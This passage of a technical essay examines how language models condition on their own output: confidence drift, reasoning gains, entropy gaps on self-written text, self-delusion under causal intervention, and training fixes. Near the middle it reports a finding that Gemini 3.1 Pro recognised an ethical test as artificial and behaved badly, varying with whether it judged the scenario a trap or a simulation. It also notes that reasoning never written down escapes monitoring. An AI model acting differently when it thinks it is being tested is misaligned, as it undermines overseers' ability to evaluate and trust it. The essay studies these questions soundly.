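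A model's confidence also drifts predictably as it reasons in writing. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) used a judge model to rate how confident a model sounded at successive steps of its reasoning. In an ideal reasoner, the starting confidence wouldn't predict the direction of the change. Here it did, and the slope of the change against starting confidence was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. On questions from a debating forum, the slope averaged 0.10 per step. If a model began 30 points more confident in one claim than in another, its confidence in the first would tend to rise by 3 points more at each step. In forecasting, steeper slopes went with worse predictions.

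The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and the judge measured only how confident the text sounded. A writer who opens cautiously and concludes boldly would also get a positive slope. Low-temperature sampling could produce some of the drift too, through the mechanism that raised 0.60 to 0.66. Still, the finding suggests that generating text can do more than sample conclusions in proportion to the probabilities the model already gave them.

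### When the answer needs working out

The largest gap opens when a model reasons before it answers. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the probability of giving an answer immediately from the probability of reaching it by way of some reasoning:

P(answer reached) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning), summed over all possible reasoning

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability 0.30 when it answers immediately. When it reasons first, its reasoning is sound 80% of the time and flawed 20% of the time. It answers correctly 95% of the time after sound reasoning and 10% of the time after flawed reasoning, so its overall probability of answering correctly is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78.

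This is consistent with the chain rule. The 0.30 is the answer's probability in texts where it comes straight after the question, and the 0.78 is its probability in texts with reasoning in between. But anyone who uses the 0.30 to predict what the model would conclude after reasoning will be badly misled.

The numbers differ because a single run of the network does a limited amount of computation. When the model writes out a step, the next run can use it, so the text serves as working memory. GPT-5.5 gets 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right without writing any steps, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), so long multiplication is no longer a good example of a task that requires them. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* proposes that companies track how much their models can do without written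 steps, since reading the text can't reveal reasoning that was never written down.

Other tasks still show a clear gap between answers read from a single run and answers given after reasoning. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Can't Jev Decide?*, gave Qwen3.8-27B a log of people joining and leaving projects and asked which projects one person belonged to at the end. It was right 77% of the time in a single run and 96% of the time when it reasoned first. It rejected a summary of the log that left out the latest change 74% of the time in a single run and 95% with reasoning. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on a different task, raising GPT-5.4's reasoning setting from none to low increased its accuracy by 20.6 points.

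Yang and colleagues mainly studied Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options in a single run. It answered 99% of real decision items correctly when Qwen needed fewer than 250 tokens of reasoning to solve them, and 50% when Qwen needed more than 4,000. Telling Jev to think step by step made no real difference, since it had nowhere to write the steps. Similar models did no better when they were built from a network already trained to reason. When Jev had to combine updates from a log that included other people's entries, it failed because it couldn't keep one person's records apart from similar ones. It combined sixteen updates without a mistake once the researchers removed everyone else's entries.

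Some of the benefit of extra tokens does not depend on their content. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on mathematics problems, answered without reasoning, rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included meaningless filler such as "1 2 3". The experimenter supplied the filler, so this gain came from additional computation and did not require feeding the model its own output.

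For most written reasoning, however, the content matters. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models either a record of 64 coin flips or a summary of the counts, then added new flips to measure how many of them the old evidence was worth. An ideal observer would treat the old evidence as worth 64 flips in both cases. Across nine models, it was worth between 20 and 53 flips as a record and between 9 and 151 as a summary. When the model first wrote out the counts in its reasoning, the old evidence was worth between 58 and 67 flips in either form. The answer followed the written count even when that count was wrong. An early mistake can therefore determine the conclusion even though the correct information is still in the input.

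This complicates the claim that a model's own draws contain no new information. They contain none about the world, but they can make explicit what the input already implied. In the invented example, reasoning raises the average probability of the correct answer from 0.30 to 0.78, which violates the martingale property. An ideal reasoner would have started at 0.78 or higher, because it would have worked everything out before its first word. A real network can't do that, so some of its departures from the property improve its accuracy, while others, such as the drift that He and colleagues measured, reduce it.

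A defender of the deflationary view can correctly reply that the reasoning texts also have fixed probabilities, and that summing over them would give 0.78 without any sampling. But to compute each term, the network has to process a reasoning text that already exists, and the loop is what normally produces those texts.

### Replies from the outside world

When a model can use tools, some of its input comes from those tools rather than from its own output. Suppose a model is used to find which of two servers is faulty, and it assigns each a probability of one half. It samples a command to restart the first server, and the log then shows that the fault has cleared. The log entry is good evidence that the first server was faulty, whereas the sampled command alone gave no information about either server.

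The probability of the whole exchange is a product in which some factors come from the network and some from the server:

P(exchange) = P_model(command) × P_world(log | command) × P_model(conclusion | command, log)

A query can obtain the network's prediction of what the log might contain without restarting anything, but it can't obtain the actual log. A command that the model might have sampled instead gets no real response either. Regenerating the reply can't undo a server restart or recall an email that the software has already sent.

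*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* accepts that language models are predictors with no separate reward or utility function, but still treats them as increasingly like agents. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to come true because the predictor holds it. "I grab that glass of water" is an example, since a person who expects to grab the glass usually does. A goal is something that the predictor expects to happen and that depends on its actions. By this definition, a prediction can also be an action once the system has some means of carrying it out, so a system that only samples from a distribution may still be acting.

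### One plan out of many

The chain rule applies to plans as it does to any other text. Suppose a model is writing two files of a program, and the second must call a function defined in the first. The function may be named "load" or "read", each with probability 0.5. In the joint distribution the names always match, so "load" with "load" and "read" with "read" each have probability 0.5, and the mixed pairs have probability zero. Someone could discover this coordination by scoring all four pairs, without generating any code.

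Choosing each name from its own probability in a separate query would produce a mismatch half the time. For the program to work, something has to pick one pair and keep to it while both files are written. In ordinary generation, the sampler picks the pair and the text records it. A caller could also score the four pairs and choose one, but then the caller would be making the choice and keeping the record. *Thinking into the Future*, by Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, describes committing to one token at every step as a limitation of ordinary sampling, because it keeps the model from exploring several continuations before choosing.

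The identity therefore proves that unadjusted sampling adds no dependence between early and late words that wasn't already in the network's probabilities. It doesn't make a distribution over plans equivalent to a single plan that something has carried out. It also doesn't show how the network arrives at its probabilities. Two networks could assign the same probability to every program even if one worked out both files before the first token and the other worked out each line only on reaching it.

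## The view that training makes the model act on its own text

The third view of the feedback loop is that base models and assistants treat their own output differently, because only an assistant's training rewards acting on it. Pre-training never feeds a model its own output, so recognising its own writing would not reduce a base model's errors. Post-training usually adjusts the network only on the assistant's turns, and developers often judge those turns by what they achieve. An assistant has to continue whatever it writes, so it can score better if it can predict its own next steps. The chain rule holds for every network, so it can't be used to determine whether base models and assistants differ in this way.

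### Why predictability helps

Li, Shi and colleagues gave an early version of this argument in *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024). A prompt leaves most of a reply open, and a base model samples from all the documents that might follow. One incoherent token can send the rest of the text off course.

They connect this to planning with the Bellman equation, a standard formula from reinforcement learning for the value of being in a state s:

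V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ], summed over all next states s′

Here R is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If every action leads to the same next states with the same probabilities, planning ahead doesn't help. If the agent can choose its next state exactly, it does at least as well as it would in a more random environment with the same reachable states. For a language model, much of the randomness comes from sampling its own later words.

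Suppose a model can open with a safe short answer worth 0.6, or with an ambitious one worth 1 if all of the next ten steps succeed and 0 otherwise. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the ambitious opening is worth 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, on average. At 99% it is worth 0.90. It beats the safe answer only if each step succeeds more than 95% of the time, so training on whole replies will favour ambitious openings only once the later steps are reliable.

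Li and colleagues conclude that an agent has to make its future actions largely predictable to its current self, while a good predictor of text has to keep all the uncertainty in real documents. They think a model of fixed capacity must trade one off against the other.

Some evidence suggests that predictability brings the benefit they describe. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) tested Llama-3-70B and its assistant version on science and mathematics questions. With cautious sampling, the base model scored 78.0% and the assistant 78.5%. When they sampled from the unadjusted probabilities, the base model fell to 63.5% and the assistant only to 75.9%.

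This much would follow if post-training made a model more confident about everything, but the third view holds only if the model's confidence depends on whose text it is continuing.

### Models trained on human feedback

Li and colleagues compared two base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions trained on human feedback. They used nine collections of text, ranging from Wikipedia to conversations with assistants. The feedback-trained versions predicted the next token worse on all nine, even the conversations, and further training on each collection didn't close the gap. The feedback also changed how the models ranked possible next words, rather than only exaggerating the differences in probability. When the models had to guess the last word of a story passage, the 70-billion-parameter base model needed 6.2 guesses on average and the feedback-trained version needed 8.6.

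The feedback-trained models were very confident on their own text, giving the top token an average probability of nearly 0.9. The base models stayed well below 0.7 on both human text and their own. On human text, the feedback-trained models were slightly less confident than the base models.

Li and colleagues also sampled 100 replies to each of 80 prompts. In the feedback-trained models, the most common sequence of ten tokens appeared in 60% of the replies to a prompt, on average. The researchers aligned the replies with software that biologists use to compare DNA and proteins, then looked for "anchor spans", stretches of at least 30 characters that appeared at the same place in at least a fifth of the replies. When a feedback-trained model was asked how Python differs from JavaScript, nearly all its replies contained the same long stretches in the same order, with varying text in between.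 The base model's replies had no such stretches, even though the researchers had adjusted its sampling so that both sets of replies were about equally varied.

They call these spans an implicit blueprint, a set of fixed points from which the model can predict where its text is going. But the model could also repeat the spans without using them to plan, just as a student who has memorised an essay would repeat whole sentences at the same points.

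The confidence result has a different weakness. It compares a model's own text with human text, and machine-written prose may be easier for any model to predict. Li and colleagues also found that the base model's internal states predicted the assistant's upcoming tokens better than the assistant's internal states predicted the base model's, which suggests this is the case.

Later studies partly confirm that post-training makes models worse at predicting other people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected the responses of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and found that base models predicted them better than post-trained models in almost every comparison. The gap was small but grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

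Assistant training doesn't always make predictions worse, though. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared pairs of base models and assistants on predicting people's choices in games such as bargaining. Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons when the games had several rounds. Assistants won by about four to one when the game had a single round, and by about two to one on choices between lotteries. People stick closer to the textbook answer in single-round games and lotteries, while over several rounds they retaliate and return favours. *SimBench* (2025) similarly found that instruction tuning helped on questions where people agreed and hurt where opinion was most divided.

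How much a model's ability to predict others suffers also depends on what developers train it for. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model trained further on human choices in experiments, predicted people better than it had before that training, including on tasks it had never seen. So training after pre-training doesn't have to make a model worse at predicting others. That weakens the claim that the trade-off is fundamental, although Centaur's developers weren't trying to make it act.

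### Five models and twenty questions

Asvin G. and Lindsey designed an experiment that separates a model's own text from text that is merely easy. They measured the entropy of each next-token prediction:

H = −Σ p log p, summed over all tokens

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 when one token has a probability of 1, 0.69 when the probability is split evenly between two tokens, and 1.39 when it is split evenly among four.

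Five assistants with 27 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families, each answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work and what causes earthquakes. The researchers then ran every model over every answer and recorded its entropy at each token. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers were simply the most predictable, all five models should have had their lowest entropy on those.

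They also put the answers in the user's turn, or in plain text with no chat format. Llama still had its lowest entropy on its own answers, though the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama showed no such gap on the same texts.

That control is weaker than it looks because the assistant wrote the "own" answers, so the base model was processing another model's text throughout. The successive versions of OLMo-3, this time with 32 billion parameters, provide a better control. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested each version on answers it had written itself and compared the result with its average on the five other models' answers.

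| Version of OLMo-3 | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text in the user's turn or plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No difference | No difference |
| After training on example answers | Lower entropy | Higher entropy |
| After training on preferences | Lower entropy | Lower entropy |
| After rewards for checkable answers | Gap widens | Gap widens most |

The gap was also larger in larger assistants. Among those with about 2 billion parameters, it was close to zero, and some had slightly higher entropy on their own text. At about 70 billion, it was between 0.1 and 0.4 nats. The exponential of the entropy gives the effective number of choices, so a large assistant had roughly 10% to 50% more effective choices per token on another model's answer than on its own.

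The paper also reports a much larger gap for Llama, whose median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages without the chat format, a more than fivefold difference in effective choices. But the web pages differ from the replies in format and subject as well as in author, so this gap is weak evidence of self-recognition. The abstract also claims that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text "across model families and size classes", which is hard to reconcile with a gap of about zero in the smallest models. The 0.1 to 0.4 nats are the better estimate.

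The effect doesn't depend on the model playing its usual character. When told to write as a pirate or a scientist, each of the five models still had its lowest entropy on its own text in that character. Llama's entropy on its own text was lower when the same character wrote and processed it, and lowest when that character was the default Assistant.

"Recognition" may be too strong a word. A model's own answers have wording and habits that it would give high probability, and it might respond the same way to a stranger who wrote like it. Asvin G. and Lindsey leave open whether the models detect style, the character's traits, or a mismatch with what they were about to write. They also report that assistants tend to settle on a topic before the first word and can sometimes detect that a reply began with a prefill. They used simple questions and models well behind the best current ones, and they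 didn't test agents carrying out tasks, whose input mixes their own text with files and search results.

### How surprise affects confidence

Part of the mechanism seems to be quite simple. The surprise of a token w is S = −log P(w), so an unlikely token has a high surprise. The researchers took a fixed context in which the model's next prediction had entropy H, added one token chosen from somewhere in that prediction, and measured the entropy H′ of the prediction after it. The results roughly followed a straight line:

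(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

When a model samples from its own unadjusted probabilities, the average surprise equals the entropy, so the term with a averages out to zero. A token more surprising than expected raises the next entropy, and a less surprising one lowers it. Another model's answer will usually contain some words to which the reader model gave low probability, and these raise the entropy of its next prediction.

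The slope a was similar for the assistant in a chat, the assistant on web text and the base model on web text. The constant β was close to zero on web text for both models, but strongly negative in the chat. If, to use invented values, a were 0.2 throughout and β were −0.1 in the chat and zero on web text, a token exactly as surprising as expected would lower the entropy by 10% in the chat and leave it unchanged on web text. A token twice as surprising as expected would raise it by 10% in the chat and 20% on web text.

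So the base model already responded to surprise, and post-training seems to have added the steady fall in the chat. I am cautious about the second conclusion because all the chat measurements come from the start of a reply. The first word of a reply often determines much of what the next few will be, which may account for some of the fall.

Interventions inside the network support the role of surprise. Pushing Llama's internal activity in the direction that tracks low surprise lowered its output entropy, and pushing it towards high surprise raised the entropy. A similar push along the directions that track entropy had almost no effect.

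### Training on text from elsewhere

The OLMo-3 results pose a problem for the third view. The models start to treat their own text differently after training on example answers, and the effect spreads after training on preferences between stored answers. Both methods are off-policy, so the model needn't write anything during training. If the effect arose because training exposed models to the consequences of their own text, it should appear when training first has them generate text.

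Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that low-surprise text may be self-reinforcing. Training on example answers makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn. Its replies then contain fewer surprising words, which makes its next predictions more confident still, because the base model already responded to low-surprise text in this way. On this account, the loop runs when someone uses the model, and training only has to provide the initial increase in confidence.

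That would explain why the gap first appears in the assistant's turn alone. It is less clear why preference training would extend the gap to the user's turn and to plain text, and the two researchers say they have no complete explanation. Accepting this reply also means dropping part of the original argument, because the network may respond differently to its own text without ever having been rewarded for recognising it. If so, leaving out rewards for consequences wouldn't be enough to prevent the effect.

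Yang and his co-authors go further and trace much of the narrowing to self-conditioning in general. They found that the effective number of choices per token usually fell as a text went on. When they replaced the beginning of the text with random tokens, the number jumped, then fell again as the model continued from its own output. Post-training affected how low the number was and how fast it fell, but the pattern appeared in both base models and assistants.

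This seems to conflict with Asvin G. and Lindsey, who found that a base model's entropy stayed roughly flat when they sampled from its unadjusted probabilities and fell only at lower temperatures. The difference may come from the sampling. Yang and colleagues discarded the least likely tokens, which, like lowering the temperature, makes each draw less surprising than the full prediction implies. Random tokens are also far stranger than a sensible answer from another model, so the experiment shows that base models settle into their own text after nonsense, but doesn't test whether they can tell their own prose from someone else's.

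In a second experiment, the same group had the base version of Llama-3-70B write most of a reply, with a much smaller assistant supplying one word whenever the base model was unsure of the next token. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the base model's predictions soon narrowed. Yang and colleagues infer that post-training mainly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", which lead into predictable text that the base model could already write. If they are right, the first few words produce much of the effect that the third view attributes to training. But the five models in the twenty-question experiment were all assistants that answered in much the same helpful manner, which can't explain why each was most confident on its own answers.

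### What a model can learn about itself from its output

A model could also learn from its text what kind of thing is writing it. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, approached this through active inference, a neuroscience theory that living things reduce the mismatch between what they predict and what they sense, either by revising the prediction or by acting on the world. They imagine a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras. To find out which figure on the screens is their own, the person could learn their hair colour or simply wave a hand.

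In 2023 they thought language models mostly lacked this second option, because the results of a model's actions reached its successors only through the next round of training, about once a year. A model with tools now gets the result of a command within the same conversation. They also wrote that a deployed model doesn't distinguish its outputs from its inputs. The entropy experiments suggest this is no longer quite true of large assistants.

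Kulveit (2026), in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, applies the idea to a dispute between the philosopher David Chalmers and Jack Lindsey. Chalmers holds that Claude realises the Assistant rather than playing it, meaning the Assistant's dispositions are Claude's own. Lindsey asks what the model is doing when it writes John F. Kennedy's side of a dialogue. The network produces both characters by the same process, so it seems odd to say it realises one and only plays the other.

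Kulveit replies that Kennedy is a poor hypothesis about what is producing the text. Unlike the real Kennedy, the model can't telephone his wife or sign a cheque, but it can write in most common human and programming languages. The Assistant fits far better, since an AI that takes itself for an assistant will find the users, Python interpreters and memory files it expects. Developers can still freely choose many of its traits, such as its name. But Kulveit doubts that anyone could tell a model it was Kennedy, train it on many programming tasks and end up with a system that took itself for a 1960s president.

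That is still a thought experiment. Any reader could also use the evidence in it, since a transcript that moves between Finnish, Tamil and Python rules out Kennedy no matter who wrote it. The loop lets the model produce such evidence, as the person at the screens does by waving.

A commenter on the essay raises a more serious objection. An accurate self-model would represent the language model as able to produce many characters and tuned by its developers towards one of them. A network could have this self-model while writing as Kennedy, just as a novelist can write in a character's voice and still know that she is the author. Evidence about the system would then favour the accurate self-model, and would favour the Assistant only if the network confused the system with the Assistant.

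### Whether confidence amounts to agency

A model's confidence about its own text is not sufficient for agency, and it is not obviously necessary either. A model stuck repeating one sentence is almost certain of its next word, and so is a model reciting memorised text. A good poker player, by contrast, bluffs at random to keep opponents guessing but is still trying to win. An agent needs some control over where its actions lead, and it can have that without being certain of each word.

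Of the four marks of apparent agency, self-predictability is most directly relevant to keeping to a plan and coordinating many steps, for the reason Li and colleagues give. It is less relevant to favouring some outcomes over others. The twenty-question experiment gave the models no outcome to prefer, and a model could explain earthquakes confidently without having any preferences.

The post *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* discusses a finding by researchers at Google DeepMind that Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified an ethical test as artificial and behaved badly anyway. Its behavior depended heavily on what kind of scenario it thought it was in. It avoided the bait if it thought the test was a trap, but was more likely to behave badly if it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a simulation. According to the post, this is because the model continues whichever story best fits the setting and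 has no fixed preference about how the story ends.

Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, explain that such evidence is hard to interpret because a system that plays an agent very well will behave like that agent in most situations. Looking inside the network doesn't settle whether the system is only playing, because a representation of a belief might be the system's own belief or one it attributes to its character. Berger and Dung discuss Chalmers's proposal that persistence separates realising a character from playing one, so that a system which never drops a character has realised it, but they think it is an open question how much persistence is enough.

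The entropy gap avoids part of this problem. It seems to belong to the network more than to any one role, since it isn't something a character says or does and it persisted when the models wrote as pirates. Still, it is a tendency to be less uncertain after familiar words. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a 2023 essay, predicted that models would come to model themselves as the loop between their actions and their inputs tightened, but it also warns against inferring goals from such a tendency. It argues that a predictor could even make the world more like its predictions without wanting anything, if people repeat its explanations and the next model trains on what they wrote.

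## Whether a model's own words count as evidence or as actions

Authors usually know things that they don't write down, and a good predictor of text learns to infer some of this knowledge from their words. The inference fails when the predictor generates the words itself, because no such knowledge went into them. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, worked out when this causes errors, which they call self-delusions, and how to correct them.

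### The prize and the frog

The main example has two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of many such rounds, which list the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

Here θ is the box that holds the prize, a is the box someone opens, and o is what comes out. The model predicts the expert's rounds well. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there, so the model predicts a prize with certainty and is always right.

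If the model chooses in the expert's place, it draws box 1 or box 2 from its own prediction, with probability 1/2 each. If it then conditions on its choice as it would on the expert's, it again predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it drew. But it will find the frog half the time.

The correction is to treat the choice as an intervention, written do(a). An intervention sets a variable from outside, so its value says nothing about its usual causes. The expert's choice depended on θ, but the model's choice came from a random draw, so each arrangement keeps its probability of 1/2:

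P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

Once the box is open, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) P(a | θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

where the sums run over all possible θ′. They differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have opened box a if the prize were in box θ. Conditioning keeps this factor and intervening drops it. The outcome counts either way, so a model that intervenes can still learn from the effects of its choice. If it opens box 1 and finds the frog, the second formula puts the prize in box 2 with certainty. The first formula gives 0/0, because the expert never finds a frog and the model has therefore ruled one out.

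Checking the martingale property doesn't reveal this error. The model's probability for box 1 is 1/2 before the choice and, averaged over its possible draws, still 1/2 afterward, as the chain rule requires. These probabilities are coherent, but they apply to rounds in which the expert chooses, not rounds in which the model does.

### When conditioning and intervening agree

If the model is given the prize's location before it chooses, its choice adds no information about the location, and both formulas give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues add that observations often nearly reveal the hidden fact, so the delusion may be negligible in many practical settings.

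The formulas also agree if the expert's choice doesn't depend on the hidden fact, because P(a | θ) is then the same for every θ and cancels. If the hidden fact affects the choice but not the outcome, the formulas give different posteriors but predict the same outcome. For example, an expert who opens the left box when cheerful reveals their mood by opening it, but their mood doesn't affect where the prize is.

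Between these extremes, the size of the error depends on how well informed the expert is. If the expert picks the right box with probability q, a model that conditions on its own random choice will give that choice a probability of q. For example, a model imitating an expert who is right 90% of the time will be 90% confident in a box it picked at random. If the expert is only guessing, the model will correctly stay at 50%.

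### Trying the levers

Ortega and colleagues also tested both rules on a game with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A fairly good expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The model imitates this expert without knowing which lever is best, so each lever starts with a probability of 0.20. Suppose it pulls lever 3:

| Result of pulling lever 3 | Probability that lever 3 is best, if the pull counts as evidence | Same probability, if the pull counts as an intervention |
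|---|---|---|
| It pays | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| It doesn't pay | 0.33 | 0.08 |

Under conditioning, lever 3 looks better even after it fails to pay. The pull multiplies its odds against any other lever by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and the failure multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so each failed pull doubles the odds. This conclusion is right for someone watching the expert, whose choice is stronger evidence than one failure, but wrong for someone pulling levers at random.

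Ortega and colleagues printed three runs of twenty pulls for each rule. In one conditioning run, the model pulled lever 3 nineteen times and won five times in all, although lever 1 was the best. It settled on lever 2 in another run and on lever 1 in the third. In all three intervention runs, the model tried several levers and ended mostly on lever 1. Three runs per rule is a small sample, but the doubling explains why the conditioning runs got stuck.

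The corrected rule amounts to Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing under uncertainty. The model draws one hypothesis about the best lever, in proportion to its current probability, and acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true. It then updates on the payout and draws again. Written out, the probability of the next action is

P(next a | do(past a), past o) = Σ P(next a | θ) P(θ | do(past a), past o)

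Pulling a lever doesn't make that lever more probable, so the model goes on trying others until the payouts favour one.

The same rule applies to words. Suppose a user writes x₁, a model writes x₂, and the user replies with x₃. The posterior for the hidden fact should be

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) P(x₁ | θ) P(θ)

The model's word x₂ still matters here because the user may be responding to it. If a restaurant chatbot guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu and the user writes "No, it's tacos", the correction makes sense only if you know the guess. The guess itself should not count as evidence about the menu.

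### An open restaurant and an order of fish

The corrected rule prevents the delusion about the prize, but in the tax example it also stops the model from answering as one consistent author. If the model treats each of its answers as an intervention, a first "yes" provides no evidence about the author, so five answers in one conversation agree no more often than answers from five separate conversations.

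When a language model conditions on its own answers, this is equivalent to drawing one author at the start and writing everything as that author. Likewise, when it conditions on its own choice of box, this is equivalent to drawing a location for the prize and acting like an expert who knows the prize is there. The drawn location could be wrong because the prize was already in one of the boxes, but the drawn author could not be wrong if nothing had determined the author before the first answer.

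Ortega and colleagues point out that the effect of an intervention depends on causal order. If the choice comes first and determines the hidden variable, as if someone put the prize in whichever box the model opened, then P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ | a), and conditioning on the choice is correct.

They don't apply this to personas or plans, so the following is an inference from their theory. A model can be wrong to treat its own output as evidence about the world but right to treat it as evidence about its own plan. Suppose it samples "The restaurant is open" without knowing whether it is. The opening hours don't depend on that sentence, so if the model then advises against ringing ahead, the advice rests on a guess. If it instead samples "I will order the fish", that sentence may settle the order, in which case the model is right to expect fish in the sentences that follow. This holds whether the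 sentence makes the choice or reports one that the network had already made.

A persona often combines the two. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise, and so always profits. A model that imitates the trader's records can't see what the trader saw, so it buys or sells with equal probability and predicts a profit either way. It can reasonably expect its next paragraph to sound like a successful trader, because it will write that paragraph, but its writing doesn't determine the stock price. By the earlier calculation, a model that writes as a novice would make a smaller error, because a novice's choices are weaker evidence about the price.

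A model's predictions about its own plan can also be wrong. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, and the experimenter then asks it to continue a game record marked as a win. Only a quarter of the random players who open with a diamond go on to win, so two-thirds of winning games open with a heart. The model therefore opens with a heart two-thirds of the time.

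Yet if the model had opened with a diamond, it would have won, because every winning game that opens with a diamond continues with diamonds. It chose its opening based on how badly other people would have played the later rounds. If the experimenters retrain it repeatedly on its own winning games, the probability of opening with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Conditioning gives the right answer about a plan only if the model predicts its own later steps rather than those of the people it learned from.

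### Training with corrections

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that teaches a model to treat its own actions as interventions. The model first predicts what the expert would do, then samples an action, which goes into the record. The expert, who can see the hidden fact, then reveals what they would have done at that point. Training raises the probability of the expert's answer, but the record continues from the model's action. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching. For observations, they use factual teaching, in which the model learns to predict what actually happened.

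In the box game, if the model opens box 1 and has to choose again before seeing what is inside, the expert's correction will be box 2 half the time. The model therefore learns that its own first choice provides no evidence about the prize.

Recorded demonstrations can't provide these corrections. If the model's action differs from the recorded one, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Using another record that begins with the model's action doesn't help, because the hidden fact may have been different in that one. More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, which Ortega and colleagues considered open in 2021.

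Later research on imitation learning, which trains systems to copy experts, has taken up the problem. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes it as a gap between the distribution of expert demonstrations and the distribution the imitator produces when it acts. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) extends earlier methods to hidden facts that change over time and that the expert only partly knows.

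Retraining a model on the results of its own actions can also help, and doesn't require an expert to correct each step. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that had 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game and five had random ones. The demonstrators knew the whole code, so the lock always opened after they moved the last switches. A small transformer trained on their games learned to expect success after its own moves. The researchers then had it play, labeled its failures, and trained it further. Their measure of delusion, the divergence between the predicted and true chances that the lock would open, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's accuracy at finding the code barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, so it had mainly learned to stop expecting success. Douglas and colleagues left tests of full-size language models to future work.

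On-policy self-distillation, now a common post-training method, resembles counterfactual teaching, though its developers had other aims. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes how it works. One copy of a model writes a reply, and a second copy, which also sees something like the reference solution, makes its own prediction at each token of that reply. Training moves the first copy's predictions towards the second's.

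*PAST* (2026) shows how such a teacher can succeed every time and still teach nothing. The task is to write T identical binary digits. An untrained student chooses each digit at random and succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), or one time in 512 for ten digits. The teacher knows the last digit the student will write and repeats it throughout, so it always succeeds. The student's earlier digits give no information about its last one, so the teacher's predictions average to an even split at every position, and the student doesn't change.

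A student that conditioned on its own first digit could solve this task easily by choosing that digit at random and copying it, which it would learn to do from complete strings written by the teacher. No outside fact determines which digit is right, so the first choice can settle it, as with the fish. A method that treats every digit as an intervention on a fact known only to the teacher misses this solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, warns of a different effect in reasoning models, where a teacher that already knows the answer stops hesitating. A student that imitates this confidence without knowing the answer is in much the same position as the model with the boxes.

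### Commands and tool results

When a model uses tools, the software tracks exactly which tokens the model wrote and which came from outside. Developers already use this information in training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends masking tool outputs so that training adjusts the model only on tokens it wrote. *Tool-Star* (2025) reports that training with several tools collapsed without the mask, although earlier work with a single tool had found no collapse.

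Masking determines which tokens the model learns to produce, but the model can still condition on all of them in the same way, so masking doesn't amount to treating actions as interventions. It also removes the training signal that Ortega and colleagues call factual teaching, because the model is never trained to predict what its commands will do.

In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions, with and without the terminal's output among the prediction targets. The models trained to predict only the commands became worse at predicting the output than the base models. Both versions of each model then received the same reward training. At 4 billion parameters, the version that had also learned to predict output solved 7.2% of 89 terminal tasks on a single attempt, compared with 5.6% for the other version.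 At 8 billion parameters, it did slightly worse on a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but better over sixteen attempts (27.0% against 23.6%).

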